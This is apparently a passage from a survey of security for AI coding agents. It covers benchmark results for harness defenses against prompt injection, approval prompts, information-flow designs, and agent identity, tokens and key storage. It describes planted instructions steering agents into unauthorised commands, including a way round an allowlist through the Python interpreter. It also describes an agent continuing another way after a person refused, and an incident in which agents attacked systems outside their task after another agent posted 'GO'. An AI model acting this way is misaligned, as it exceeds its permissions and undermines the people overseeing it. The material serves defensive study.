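The starting rates differ so much because each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks. Without any protection, the attacks used to test read-only mode mostly failed, while those used to test the command allowlist nearly always worked. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank the mechanisms. Read-only mode lowered attack success by only 7.5 percentage points, but the starting rate was only 8.3%.

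With auto-approve off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the requests in place of a person, so the 29.2% is the attack success rate against a model reviewer. That rate varied widely between harnesses. In Codex, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded. In Qwen Code, none did, but useful work fell to 50%. Gemini CLI did best, with 3.3% attack success and 94.6% useful work. Turning on auto-approve raised its useful work by only 2.3 points and let every attack succeed.

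Network isolation reduced useful work by 24.5 points, with almost all of the loss in steps that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install packages from a registry, and a planted script used the installation to send data to an attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the script and the installation. A rule allowing access only to the registry would probably have blocked the attacker's server and let the packages through.

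Read-only mode caused an even larger drop, 34.0 points, because most of the work required changing files. The drop varied by task. Codex lost only about 4 points when auditing bicycle dispatch records, but 67 when building a food-ordering feature.

The command allowlist halved attack success with little downside, but some attacks still got through. In one trial with Qwen Code, the agent's task was to write a parser for command-line options, and planted notes described an unauthorised checking program as a required step. Qwen Code blocked the program, but the allowlist permitted the Python interpreter, and allowing an interpreter in effect allows any program written in its language. After finishing its legitimate tests, the agent ran the checking program through the interpreter.

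The allowlist also increased the computing needed. Across the six harnesses, the model processed 79.4 million tokens, up from 35.0 million for the same tasks, presumably in part because agents tried other commands after a refusal. Claude Code accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

The denylist result can be reconciled with ShellSieve's finding that most real denylists are fragile, because ShellSieve searched for bypasses, whereas these attacks steered the agent towards particular commands and did not adapt when a command failed. The improvement came from only one of the two tasks, since the attack in the other never worked. gptme is not in the comparison because its built-in denylist cannot be turned off, and 40% of attack checks succeeded there with the list active. In the other harnesses, useful work rose partly because the denylist stopped agents from copying a signing key into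 their reports, and reports containing the key failed their checks.

The 46.9% for path restriction combines very different results from four harnesses. Codex and gptme stopped every attack, while Claude Code and Qwen Code stopped almost none. The attacks used helper programs to write or delete files outside the permitted folders. Codex's operating-system sandbox applies the path restriction to anything these programs do. Claude Code and Qwen Code probably failed because they checked only the paths named in the model's requests.

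Tool permissions had a similar gap. They stopped nearly all attacks that needed a forbidden tool, but 185 of the 195 successful attack checks came from one task, in which false business records led the agent to misuse a database tool it was allowed to use. The prompt-injection filter, tested only in gptme, looks for explicit attack phrases, so it misses instructions written as ordinary work steps.

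Project trust reduced useful work by 20 points, entirely because Gemini CLI would not start in an untrusted folder. The other four harnesses lost no useful work, and the success rate of attacks on them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

These results come from one model. Attacks would succeed less often to begin with against a model that more often ignores planted text, while a more capable model might find more ways around the same rule. The researchers also wrote the attacks in advance, so an attacker who had studied the rules might succeed even where the measured rate is near zero. Every trial contained an attack, so the 95.6% figure does not estimate how often auto-approve leads to harm in daily use. The direction of the auto-approve result is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere, since it was the same in all six harnesses.

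### The trouble with asking a person

The benchmark used a model to review requests, whereas human reviewers can get bored. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most requests are legitimate, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself, but it makes the rare bad request easy to miss.

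*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports show how approval fails but not how often.

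According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. Fuller previews exist mainly for file edits and whole plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that previewing a command's effects would lead developers to review it more closely. It found that most developers thought supervising agents was demanding, even when the agents reduced their workload.

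Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The study also warns that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit or time pressure, which is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to decide future permissions.

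*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to one specific effect, so that an agent cannot use it for something else. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks, averaging 0.75 approval prompts per task. But an attacker who flooded the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when the system limited the requests, and every time when it did not.

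### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Some newer designs track where data came from so that they can ask people for approval less often. They build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes. In this pattern, one model calls tools, while a second model with no tools reads any untrusted text. The first model refers to the second's answers by name without seeing their contents, so an instruction hidden in a document never reaches the model that can act.

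CaMeL, published in 2025, extended this idea by tracking individual pieces of data. The first model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs it and tags every value with its source. If the program needs an address from an email, the second model extracts it, and the address keeps the tag "untrusted". Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

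CaMeL can be more selective than a network allowlist because it can check where the contents of an outgoing email came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). What it blocks depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives an example policy that rejects an untrusted subject or body but accepts an untrusted recipient. Under that policy, an attacker could not write the email but might influence who receives it.

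*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and identifies another limit. Untrusted data can determine which of a program's existing branches runs, even though it cannot add a step. If the parser agent's program opens a draft when the tests pass and keeps working when they fail, a falsified test result can make it open the draft early.

CaMeL's restricted Python also makes some programs impossible to write. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) avoids this by using Scala 3 instead, whose compiler checks how a program handles sensitive data before the program runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes a different restriction by letting the model that reads untrusted text call some tools, and labels on the data limit which ones it can call.

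This approach is a poor fit for coding agents. The parser agent can't write its whole program in advance because it has to read the repository to find the bug, and nobody can reliably predict from a shell command's text what it will do.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) fixes the agent's permissions in advance but leaves its plan open. For the parser bug, a model would see only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and would propose permission to run the tests and edit the source folder. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it before the agent opens any file. The main agent can then give sub-agents narrower permissions, so that one may edit only `src/parser.py` and another may run the tests but edit nothing. If the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key, the sub-agent that reads it has no permission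 to replace the key.

On five Python repair tasks, the attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 trials under this design and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three less restrictive designs. The agents completed 68 repairs under this design and 68 to 72 under the others. The design does not keep data secret, and it still needs a sandbox because running the tests also runs the project's code.

Flowsh, the system built by Kim and colleagues, does address secrecy. It is a shell, the program that runs an agent's commands, and it gives each piece of data a label with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. A command's label combines the labels of everything that might have influenced it:

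```
command = agent's context ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted
```

The symbol ⊔ means "take the stricter of each part". One untrusted input makes the whole command untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the output. If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one file, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a result based on both.

Suppose the developer labels the parser's source code as trusted and readable by the developer and the code host. The policy lets untrusted commands edit ordinary project files but not Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. It also lets untrusted commands send data only to sites allowed to read that data.

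| The agent's step | The command's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the source code | Trusted; developer and code host | Allowed |
| Downloads a stranger's bug report | Becomes untrusted; same readers | Allowed, because nothing untrusted prompted the request |
| Edits the parser and runs the tests | Untrusted; same readers | Allowed; the edited file becomes untrusted |
| Follows a hidden instruction to add a Git hook | Untrusted; same readers | Flowsh holds the change and asks the developer |
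| Follows another to send the code to an unknown site | Untrusted; same readers | Flowsh blocks the request before it leaves |
| Uploads the draft to the code host | Untrusted; same readers | Allowed |

The developer has to consider only the two hostile steps. For the Git hook, the command has already run, but its changes are in a separate layer that other programs on the computer can't use, so the prompt can list the protected files the command tried to change. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh checks them beforehand.

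Because Flowsh labels cautiously, the edited parser stays untrusted in later sessions, and reading it may lead to more prompts. Flowsh also labels whole sites rather than individual pages, so in the last step it could not distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's on the same code host.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On office work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. In a separate test of 19 attack cases with no approvals available, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after the injection.

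### When the world changes after the check

Suppose a developer reads a test file, finds it harmless and approves the command that runs it. Before the command starts, another agent changes the file. The command still matches the approval, but it now runs code the developer hasn't read. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Agents are prone to this flaw because they may check something in one tool call and act on it several calls later, after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to the problem in AI agents. It tested three defenses: rewriting the user's prompt so that the agent would plan more safely, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and merging the check and the action into one tool. According to Rashidi, the three together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. A later study found the same weakness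 in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Some versions could run the project's code before the user answered. Another flaw let a malicious project steal data, including keys for Anthropic's service, also before the user answered. Both flaws have been fixed.

Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. If the parser agent keeps write access after a repair, a later injection can use it. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask ends. For the test file, the harness could record a fingerprint of the approved contents and check that the file still matches immediately before running it, ideally using a private copy that no other program can change. Flowsh avoids part of the problem by checking file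 changes after the command has made them but before they take effect.

### Fewer attempts are not containment

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its assigned task, and used it to compare a model's behaviour with and without a production harness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says preliminary results show that this tendency can fall, with the Codex harness and system prompt that customers use, to less than 1% of its level with the simpler prompts used for research models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a more than 100-fold drop, but attributes it to the ChatGPT harness.

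Either way the reduction is large, which suggests that the incident is weak evidence of how often the same model would misbehave in an ordinary product. But the comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't separate the effect of enforced rules from that of advice. It also measures only how often the model tries to misbehave, not what happens when it does. If half of all runs had attacked outside systems before the change, 1% of that rate would still be one run in 200, and a large company may have millions of runs.

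In the July incident, the shared package cache also let one agent's success help many others. One agent stopped after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but continued when another agent posted "GO". Throughout a long task, messages like that can influence an agent alongside its system prompt.

OpenAI also found that auto-review, a Codex feature that has a second model check sensitive actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Staff would have had a good chance of noticing the attack, though some dangerous actions would still have gone through. OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes and tighter network controls for its research systems, which can stop attempts that the prompt didn't prevent and the reviewer missed.

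## How does a service know which agent is calling, and on whose behalf?

When the parser agent tries to open its draft pull request, the code host receives only a network request and can't inspect the sandbox or the harness's rules. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, divides the host's decision into several questions: which software is calling, what authority it has, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person it ultimately acts for. If the agent belongs to another company, the host may also need to answer these questions without contacting that company during the call.

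A shared API key doesn't identify which agent is calling or on whose behalf. It is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and anyone with a copy can use it. If a company gives one key to five agents, the service can't tell them apart and can block a misbehaving agent only by cutting off all five. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

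If the agent uses the developer's login instead, the host wrongly identifies it as the developer. The agent can do everything the developer can, including merge, and the log attributes its actions to the developer. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* gives the example of an agent that uses a person's credentials to deploy unauthorised changes to production systems, leaving logs that implicate that person.

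The problem is large because companies have so much software with its own credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, though their count includes service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as well as agents.

### Giving running software a name

Engineers had already solved much of this for ordinary cloud programs that call one another. They give each running program a workload identity, which is a verifiable name for the software rather than a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for such names. The parser agent's name might be `spiffe://example.com/agents/parser-fixer`, where `example.com` is the organisation's trust domain and `/agents/parser-fixer` identifies the workload.

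SPIRE, the main software for issuing SPIFFE identities, has a central server and a small helper program on each machine. It works as follows:

1. **Verify the machine.** The helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is on, such as a document signed by the cloud provider or a signature from a security chip. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper its own credential.
2. **Look up the registration entry.** An administrator has already created an entry that links the parser agent's name to the machines where it may run and the properties its process must have, such as a particular user account and container image.
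3. **Match the process.** The harness asks the helper for an identity through a local connection, without a password. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling, then compares that process's properties with the entry.
4. **Deliver and rotate the credential.** If they match, the harness receives a private key and a certificate with the agent's name and the matching public key. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and the helper replaces them about halfway through. SPIRE can also issue short-lived tokens.

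The container doesn't need a starting password, so an attacker can't steal one from it. But the name is only as reliable as the kernel, the helper, the server and the administrators who can edit the entries. The server may also rely on hardware attestation.

The helper identifies a process by its properties. If the model's generated code runs in the same container and under the same user account as the harness, it may match the same entry and get the same credential. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to credentials. In practice, this means separating the harness from the generated code, as Anthropic did, or at least running them under user accounts that SPIRE can distinguish.

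Nor can a process identity show which of several tasks a harness is working on, or whether hostile text has influenced it.

### What counts as one agent?

A parser agent may run as ten copies at once, switch to a new model next week and work for a different developer every hour. OpenAI therefore describes the agent's identity as a combination of facets, each used to answer a different question about the agent.

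| Facet | What it identifies | Example for the parser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The software behind the agent, with evidence of its origin and integrity | Versions of the harness, model and plugins |
| Runtime | The workload doing the work | The `parser-fixer` process on a build server |
| Task | The job, its limits and who requested it | Fix the parser bug for one developer; draft only |
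| Client and session | The program making requests and its current session | The harness, in a session that began at 11:50 |

Separate facets let a security team respond more precisely. If a plugin turns out to be malicious, the bill of materials shows which agents used it. If hostile text has misled one agent, the team can cancel that task and let the other nine copies continue.

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes three deployment patterns. A standalone agent gets its own key pair, created in secure hardware, and a certificate tied to the environment where it runs. A user-delegated agent receives short-lived tokens that identify the user and the permitted actions, and services check these tokens at every call. Agents in a crew share one service account and carry a label for their group.

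The crew pattern is convenient, but it brings back part of the shared-key problem: the service can identify the group but not the member. It also fits poorly with CoSAI's own advice that each running copy of an agent should have its own identity. A crew that can change production systems should probably follow that advice.

CoSAI recommends matching the controls to the risk. An agent that answers public questions can use a narrow service account with short-lived credentials, while one that handles payments needs temporary identities, explicit delegation and human approval. To deal with unknown outside agents, a service can keep a registry of approved agents or check signed credentials with each request. CoSAI recommends giving unknown agents conservative permissions at first, such as read-only access.

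### Passing on part of a person's authority

The code host can tell from a workload identity that the parser agent is calling, but not that a developer asked it to. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, adds that information. The developer logs in to an authorisation server in a browser and approves the access there, so the agent never handles the developer's password. The server then sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity.

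Suppose the company's server issues this token at 11:50 UTC on 5 December 2026, with a life of ten minutes:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "sub":   "developer-217",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/parser-fixer" },
  "aud":   "https://login.example.com",
  "scope": "repo:read tests:run pr:draft",
  "exp":   1796472000
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agent uses, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The scope lists the permitted actions. The expiry, here 12:00, is written in seconds since the start of 1970. The issuer (`iss`) signs the whole token, so any change to it makes the signature invalid.

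This first token covers the whole task, and its audience is the authorisation server, so the agent can use it only to obtain narrower tokens. The agent does this through token exchange, an OAuth extension (RFC 8693).

The agent opens the draft through a connector, an MCP server that translates its tool calls into requests to the code host. The harness sends the authorisation server the task token, proof of its own identity, and the audience and scope it wants. The authorisation server checks these against its policy and issues a second token for the connector. The connector then exchanges that token for a third, which the code host will accept.

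| | Task token | After the first hop | After the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Developer 217 | Developer 217 | Developer 217 |
| Current actor | Parser agent | Parser agent | Connector, acting for the parser agent |
| Audience | Authorisation server | Connector | Code host |
| Scope | Read code, run tests, open draft | Read code, open draft | Open draft |
| Expiry | 12:00 | 11:57 | 11:55 |

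The token that reaches the code host contains the whole chain:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "sub":   "developer-217",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/tools/code-connector",
             "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/parser-fixer" } },
  "aud":   "https://code.example.com",
  "scope": "pr:draft",
  "exp":   1796471700
}
```

Someone who stole this token could open a draft until 11:55, but could not read the code with it or use it at another service. If the connector had forwarded its own token, someone who stole it from the code host would have gained read access too. Kasselman and colleagues warn that tools should not forward tokens for this reason.

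Whether a token exchange narrows permissions depends on the authorisation server's policy, because RFC 8693 defines how to request an exchange but does not require the new token to carry fewer permissions. CoSAI says that scope should narrow at each hop and must never exceed the delegating party's own permissions. It also recommends limiting the length of the delegation chain.

Under RFC 8693, the code host should base its decision on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only. A company that wants to reject requests that passed through an unapproved sub-agent therefore has to do so at the authorisation server, before the server issues the next token.

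The formats also differ. CoSAI puts the agent's name in the `act` field, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, an older OAuth field for the requesting application. A service that reads only one of these fields could accept a valid token without knowing which agent was calling. Shared agents are another difficulty because the `sub` field holds only one subject. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes agents that act for several users among the cases that need robust authorisation, but when an agent answers a whole team's questions in a group chat, there is no obvious name to put in that field.

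### When someone steals a token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A service can make a stolen copy useless by requiring the caller to prove that it also holds a private key.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group that is turning the SPIFFE model into internet standards, has drafted one way to do this. The agent's identity token contains a public key, and the harness keeps the matching private key. For each request, the harness creates and signs a small proof containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the identity token. The proof can also include a hash of a related token, such as one that authorises a particular transaction. The service checks the signature with the public key.

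A thief who copies the tokens from a log cannot sign a new proof, so the service refuses the request. If the thief also copied a recent proof, replaying it might work for a short time unless the service records the unique numbers it has already accepted.

Another method is mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. The authorisation server can tie a token to the agent's certificate so that the token works only over that agent's connections. But many companies route traffic through proxies that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Signed requests avoid this problem, though the signature protects only the parts of the request it covers.

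Neither method helps if an attacker controls the harness, because the attacker can use the private key without copying it.

A short lifetime limits the damage when theft succeeds. If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its life and nobody cancels it, the average time left is half its full lifetime:

```
90-day key:       90 days ÷ 2     =  45 days
10-minute token:  10 minutes ÷ 2  =  5 minutes
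```

On average, the stolen key lasts 12,960 times as long as a stolen ten-minute token. Short lifetimes help most when credentials leak into logs, crash reports and backups, because a ten-minute token will almost always have expired before anyone finds it. But an attacker who is ready to act at once may need only a few seconds to copy a repository. A short lifetime also makes little difference if the attacker can keep reading new tokens as they arrive.

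### Stopping a task and cancelling its tokens

Suppose a security team discovers at 11:53 that hostile text has misled the parser agent, and shuts down the harness. The connector may already have its token for the code host, valid until 11:55, and could still submit the draft. If the team instead cancels the token but leaves the harness running, the host may refuse the draft, but the agent can still edit files and use its other credentials. OpenAI therefore advises companies to prepare to do both, and to check afterwards that work already delegated to other services has stopped.

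Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately. The code host can check the signature and expiry of the tokens shown above without contacting the server that issued them. This is fast, but the host will accept a cancelled token until it expires unless it is notified of the cancellation.

One alternative is an opaque token, a reference with no readable contents. The host has to look it up with the authorisation server, so a cancellation can take effect at the next lookup. This adds a network call and makes the host depend on the server being available.

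Services can also subscribe to security alerts through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework. When an alert reports a revoked session or increased risk, Kasselman and colleagues require the recipient to stop using any token or cached decision that is no longer valid. This works across several services only if each one subscribes and acts promptly.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Waiting two minutes for a token to expire may be good enough when an agent is writing a harmless draft, but it is too slow for a payment. CoSAI recommends near-immediate revocation as well as tokens that last seconds or minutes. Revoking one delegation should also revoke every token derived from it, which is hardest to guarantee when the last service in the chain belongs to another company.

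### A correctly identified agent can still be misled

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. A user who did not have permission to change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to do something the user was not allowed to do.

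The parser agent is vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose the developer can read two private repositories, and a contractor can read the parser's but not the other. The contractor plants a comment in the parser's code with an instruction for the agent to copy a file from the other repository into its draft. The agent's tokens are genuine, with the right subject, actor and audience, and `repo:read` covers both repositories, so the code host has no reason to refuse either the read or the draft.

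A more specific permission would stop this. OAuth has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, with which the authorisation server can replace the broad scope with a structured description:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":       "repository",
  "locations":  ["https://code.example.com"],
  "identifier": "example/parser",
  "actions":    ["read", "open_draft"]
}]
```

The code host would now reject the attempt to read the second repository, whatever the agent had been told. The agent could still leak something from the parser repository or write a bad fix.

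Services can also combine conditions about the agent, the user and the action. CoSAI gives the example of an invoice agent that may make a payment only if it acts for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. Checking the user as well as the agent prevents someone with few rights from using the agent's broader rights. CoSAI also suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it handles sensitive data and blocking it from external services until someone clears the mark. In the two-repository example, however, the leak goes through a service that the agent must use.

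A transaction token is narrower still. It ties the authority to the details of one transaction, such as the amount of a payment, so nobody can reuse it with different details. In September 2026, participants on the IETF's WIMSE mailing list were discussing how to tie OAuth permissions to the exact arguments of a tool call, so that nobody could change them after approval. But if hostile text had already led the model to choose the attacker's arguments, the token would still authorise them.

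CoSAI's optional "intent" field, which describes what the agent is trying to do, has the same weakness if the model fills it in, because a misled model may describe the task falsely. The field is more useful if a trusted program writes it from the user's original request.

A person can catch some of these cases, but Kasselman and colleagues don't consider clicking "approve" in the harness enough. They want the authorisation server to record the approval and issue a matching permission, for instance after sending a notification to the user's phone, so that a compromised harness can't fake an approval. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary mid-task.

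All these designs need someone to decide in advance which permissions a task such as "fix the parser bug" requires. Kasselman and colleagues leave this decision out of scope, while Bouras and colleagues give it to a model. If the decision is poor, a company with strong identities and short-lived tokens can still give the agent far more authority than the task needs.

### How settled are the standards?

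SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange are established. The standards for combining them in agents are still drafts.

Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, reached version 03 in July 2026. OpenAI's August guide lists it as an individual draft, but the WIMSE group has since adopted it. By 9 September, the draft's IETF page showed that draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved the contents.

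WIMSE's own drafts are further along. In June the IETF listed seven active drafts from the group, covering architecture, identifiers, credentials and authentication. By early September the proof-token draft was at version 02, and the draft on signed web requests was in last call, the group's final review. According to API Evangelist, none of the group's work had yet become an RFC, the IETF's form of published standard.

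IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 3 June, records strong interest in the agent draft and some doubts. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the document felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear when WIMSE was enough and when a company also needed OAuth. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said every conversation with large companies eventually turned to how agents should authenticate. In August, Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, proposed a more specific method based on workload identity.

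Companies can stop using fixed keys before these drafts are final. The minutes link to instructions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake for workload identity federation, in which a customer's software exchanges an identity from its own platform for access to the provider's service.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, community-built open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

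In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to build and document working examples with commercial products. The project would cover agents inside a company and leave untrusted outside agents for later. The questions they raise include how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

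In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". NCCoE had released a summary of the first round of comments and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet published its planned practice guide.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents, and Booth and colleagues note that it follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which consolidates the older rules. The November 2025 version of MCP requires the agent's software to specify which server a token is for, and forbids that server from passing the token on to another service. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A server running locally on the developer's laptop gets its credentials from its environment, often as a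 long-lived API key.

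## Where are keys kept, and who can use them?

An agent relies on other secrets besides the long-lived API key in a local tool server's environment. Depending on which secret they steal, a thief could do little more than open a draft or could forge permissions for a whole company.

| Secret | Example | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Service credential | The parser agent's token for the code host | Act as the agent there, within the token's limits |
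| Identity key | The private key behind the agent's workload identity | Impersonate the agent and request new tokens |
| Token-signing key | The authorisation server's private key | Forge tokens for any user and any agent |
| Software-signing key | A publisher's key for harness or plugin updates | Make a malicious update look genuine |
| Data key | The key for session logs or the agent's memory | Read the records and, with write access, plant false memories |
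| Weights key | The key for a stored model file | Decrypt a stolen copy and run it without the provider's safeguards |

A company can cancel a stolen token but not a stolen data key, because a thief who also has the encrypted files can decrypt them on another computer.

### A hierarchy of keys

If a company encrypted every session log with one key, stealing that key would expose them all. Envelope encryption gives each file its own key, then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with another. The root key at the top of this hierarchy stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that does cryptographic calculations internally and never releases the root key in readable form.

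```
Root key (stays in the HSM)
      |  wraps
Key-encryption key for the parser project
      |  wraps
Data key for one session log
      |  encrypts
Session log
```

In a strict design, the process works as follows:

1. The HSM generates the root key and a key-encryption key for the parser project. It wraps the project's key with the root key and outputs only the wrapped version, which the company's key service can keep in an ordinary database.
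2. When the harness saves a session log, the storage service asks for a data key. The HSM unwraps the project's key internally, generates a random data key and returns two copies, one readable and one wrapped with the project's key.
3. The storage service encrypts the log with the readable copy, then erases that copy from memory. It stores the wrapped copy beside the log.
4. To read the log later, the storage service sends back the wrapped data key. The key service checks the caller's permission, and the HSM returns the readable key.

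Someone who steals the disks and the key service's database gets only encrypted logs and wrapped keys. But the data keys leave the HSM, because sending every log through it would be too slow. An attacker who controls the storage service while it reads a log can therefore copy that log's key. Model weights have a similar weakness, since the inference service must decrypt them to run the model.

A laptop can use a shorter key hierarchy. AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes SHADI, open-source software for running agents. SHADI encrypts an agent's memory and keeps the key in the operating system's password store. *Architecture* does not claim that SHADI protects secrets if an attacker takes over the operating system.

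### Using a key without copying it

An attacker who copies a signing key can sign anything, anywhere, without leaving a trace in the owner's logs. If the key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), an attacker with access to the HSM has to send it a request for every signature. The owner can log those requests, limit their number and cut off access.

The hardware makes copying a key expensive but not impossible. Garrett (2026) estimates in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a private key from a TPM, a security chip found in many computers, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would deter most thieves from attacking one developer's laptop, but not from attacking a chip that held a software company's signing key.

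SHADI's policy distinguishes four things a program may do with a secret: read it, use it for a narrower operation, have it delivered to another program, or sign or authenticate with it. Suppose the parser's tests need a database password. On macOS and Linux, SHADI can deliver the password to the test program without giving it to the agent that starts the program. The test program asks a local broker for the password and presents a one-time number. The broker checks which process is asking, the location of its executable and, optionally, the executable's hash. It then releases the password once and closes the channel.

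This keeps unapproved programs from receiving the password, but an approved program may still run unapproved code. If the approved program is a Python interpreter, its hash stays the same whatever script it runs, including one the agent has just edited. It would be safer to give the password to a small program that only sets up the test database.

Permission to use a key can also lead to lasting damage. If an agent may ask an HSM to sign software releases, hostile text could lead the agent to request a signature for a malicious one. The signature would remain valid after the company removed the agent's access. An attacker who controls a service with permission to unwrap data keys can unwrap them one by one and keep the unwrapped keys. Limits on the number of requests and a separate check of what the HSM is about to sign both help.

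### The coding agent with and without a broker

In the simplest set-up, the harness puts the code host's token in an environment variable, a named value that programs started in the container inherit. If a failing test prints its environment variables, the token goes with the test's output to the inference service and into the session log.

With a credential broker, the container holds only a placeholder. The agent sends its request through a proxy, which replaces the placeholder with the token:

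```
Leaves the container:    POST /example/parser/pulls
                         Authorization: placeholder

Reaches the code host:   POST /example/parser/pulls
                         Authorization: Bearer the-real-token
```

Before making the replacement, the proxy identifies the container and checks that the container's task is allowed to open a draft in this repository. It then sends the request over its own encrypted connection and passes the reply back. OpenAI recommends this way of keeping longer-lived credentials out of the agent's context window.

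The proxy has to tie each secret to a destination. Otherwise, an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real token. The proxy should also remove secrets from replies, because some services have diagnostic pages that repeat whatever headers they receive.

| Hostile text tells the agent to | Token in the container | Token in the broker |
|---|---|---|
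| Post the token in a public comment | The attacker gets a working token | The attacker gets a placeholder |
| Save the token for use after the task | It works until it expires or someone cancels it | The agent has nothing useful to save |
| Merge the draft | The code host must refuse | The broker or the code host can refuse |
| Put private code in a permitted draft | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the last case, the broker is a confused deputy because it adds the token to a request that follows all the rules. Stopping this leak would require checking the contents of the draft or putting tighter limits on what the agent may read.

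The broker also becomes a target. It may hold credentials for hundreds of agents, and the proxy has to read the contents of requests to change them. An attacker who takes over the broker therefore gains more than they would by breaking into a single container. A company can reduce the damage by running separate brokers for separate teams and by having them request short-lived tokens instead of storing permanent keys.

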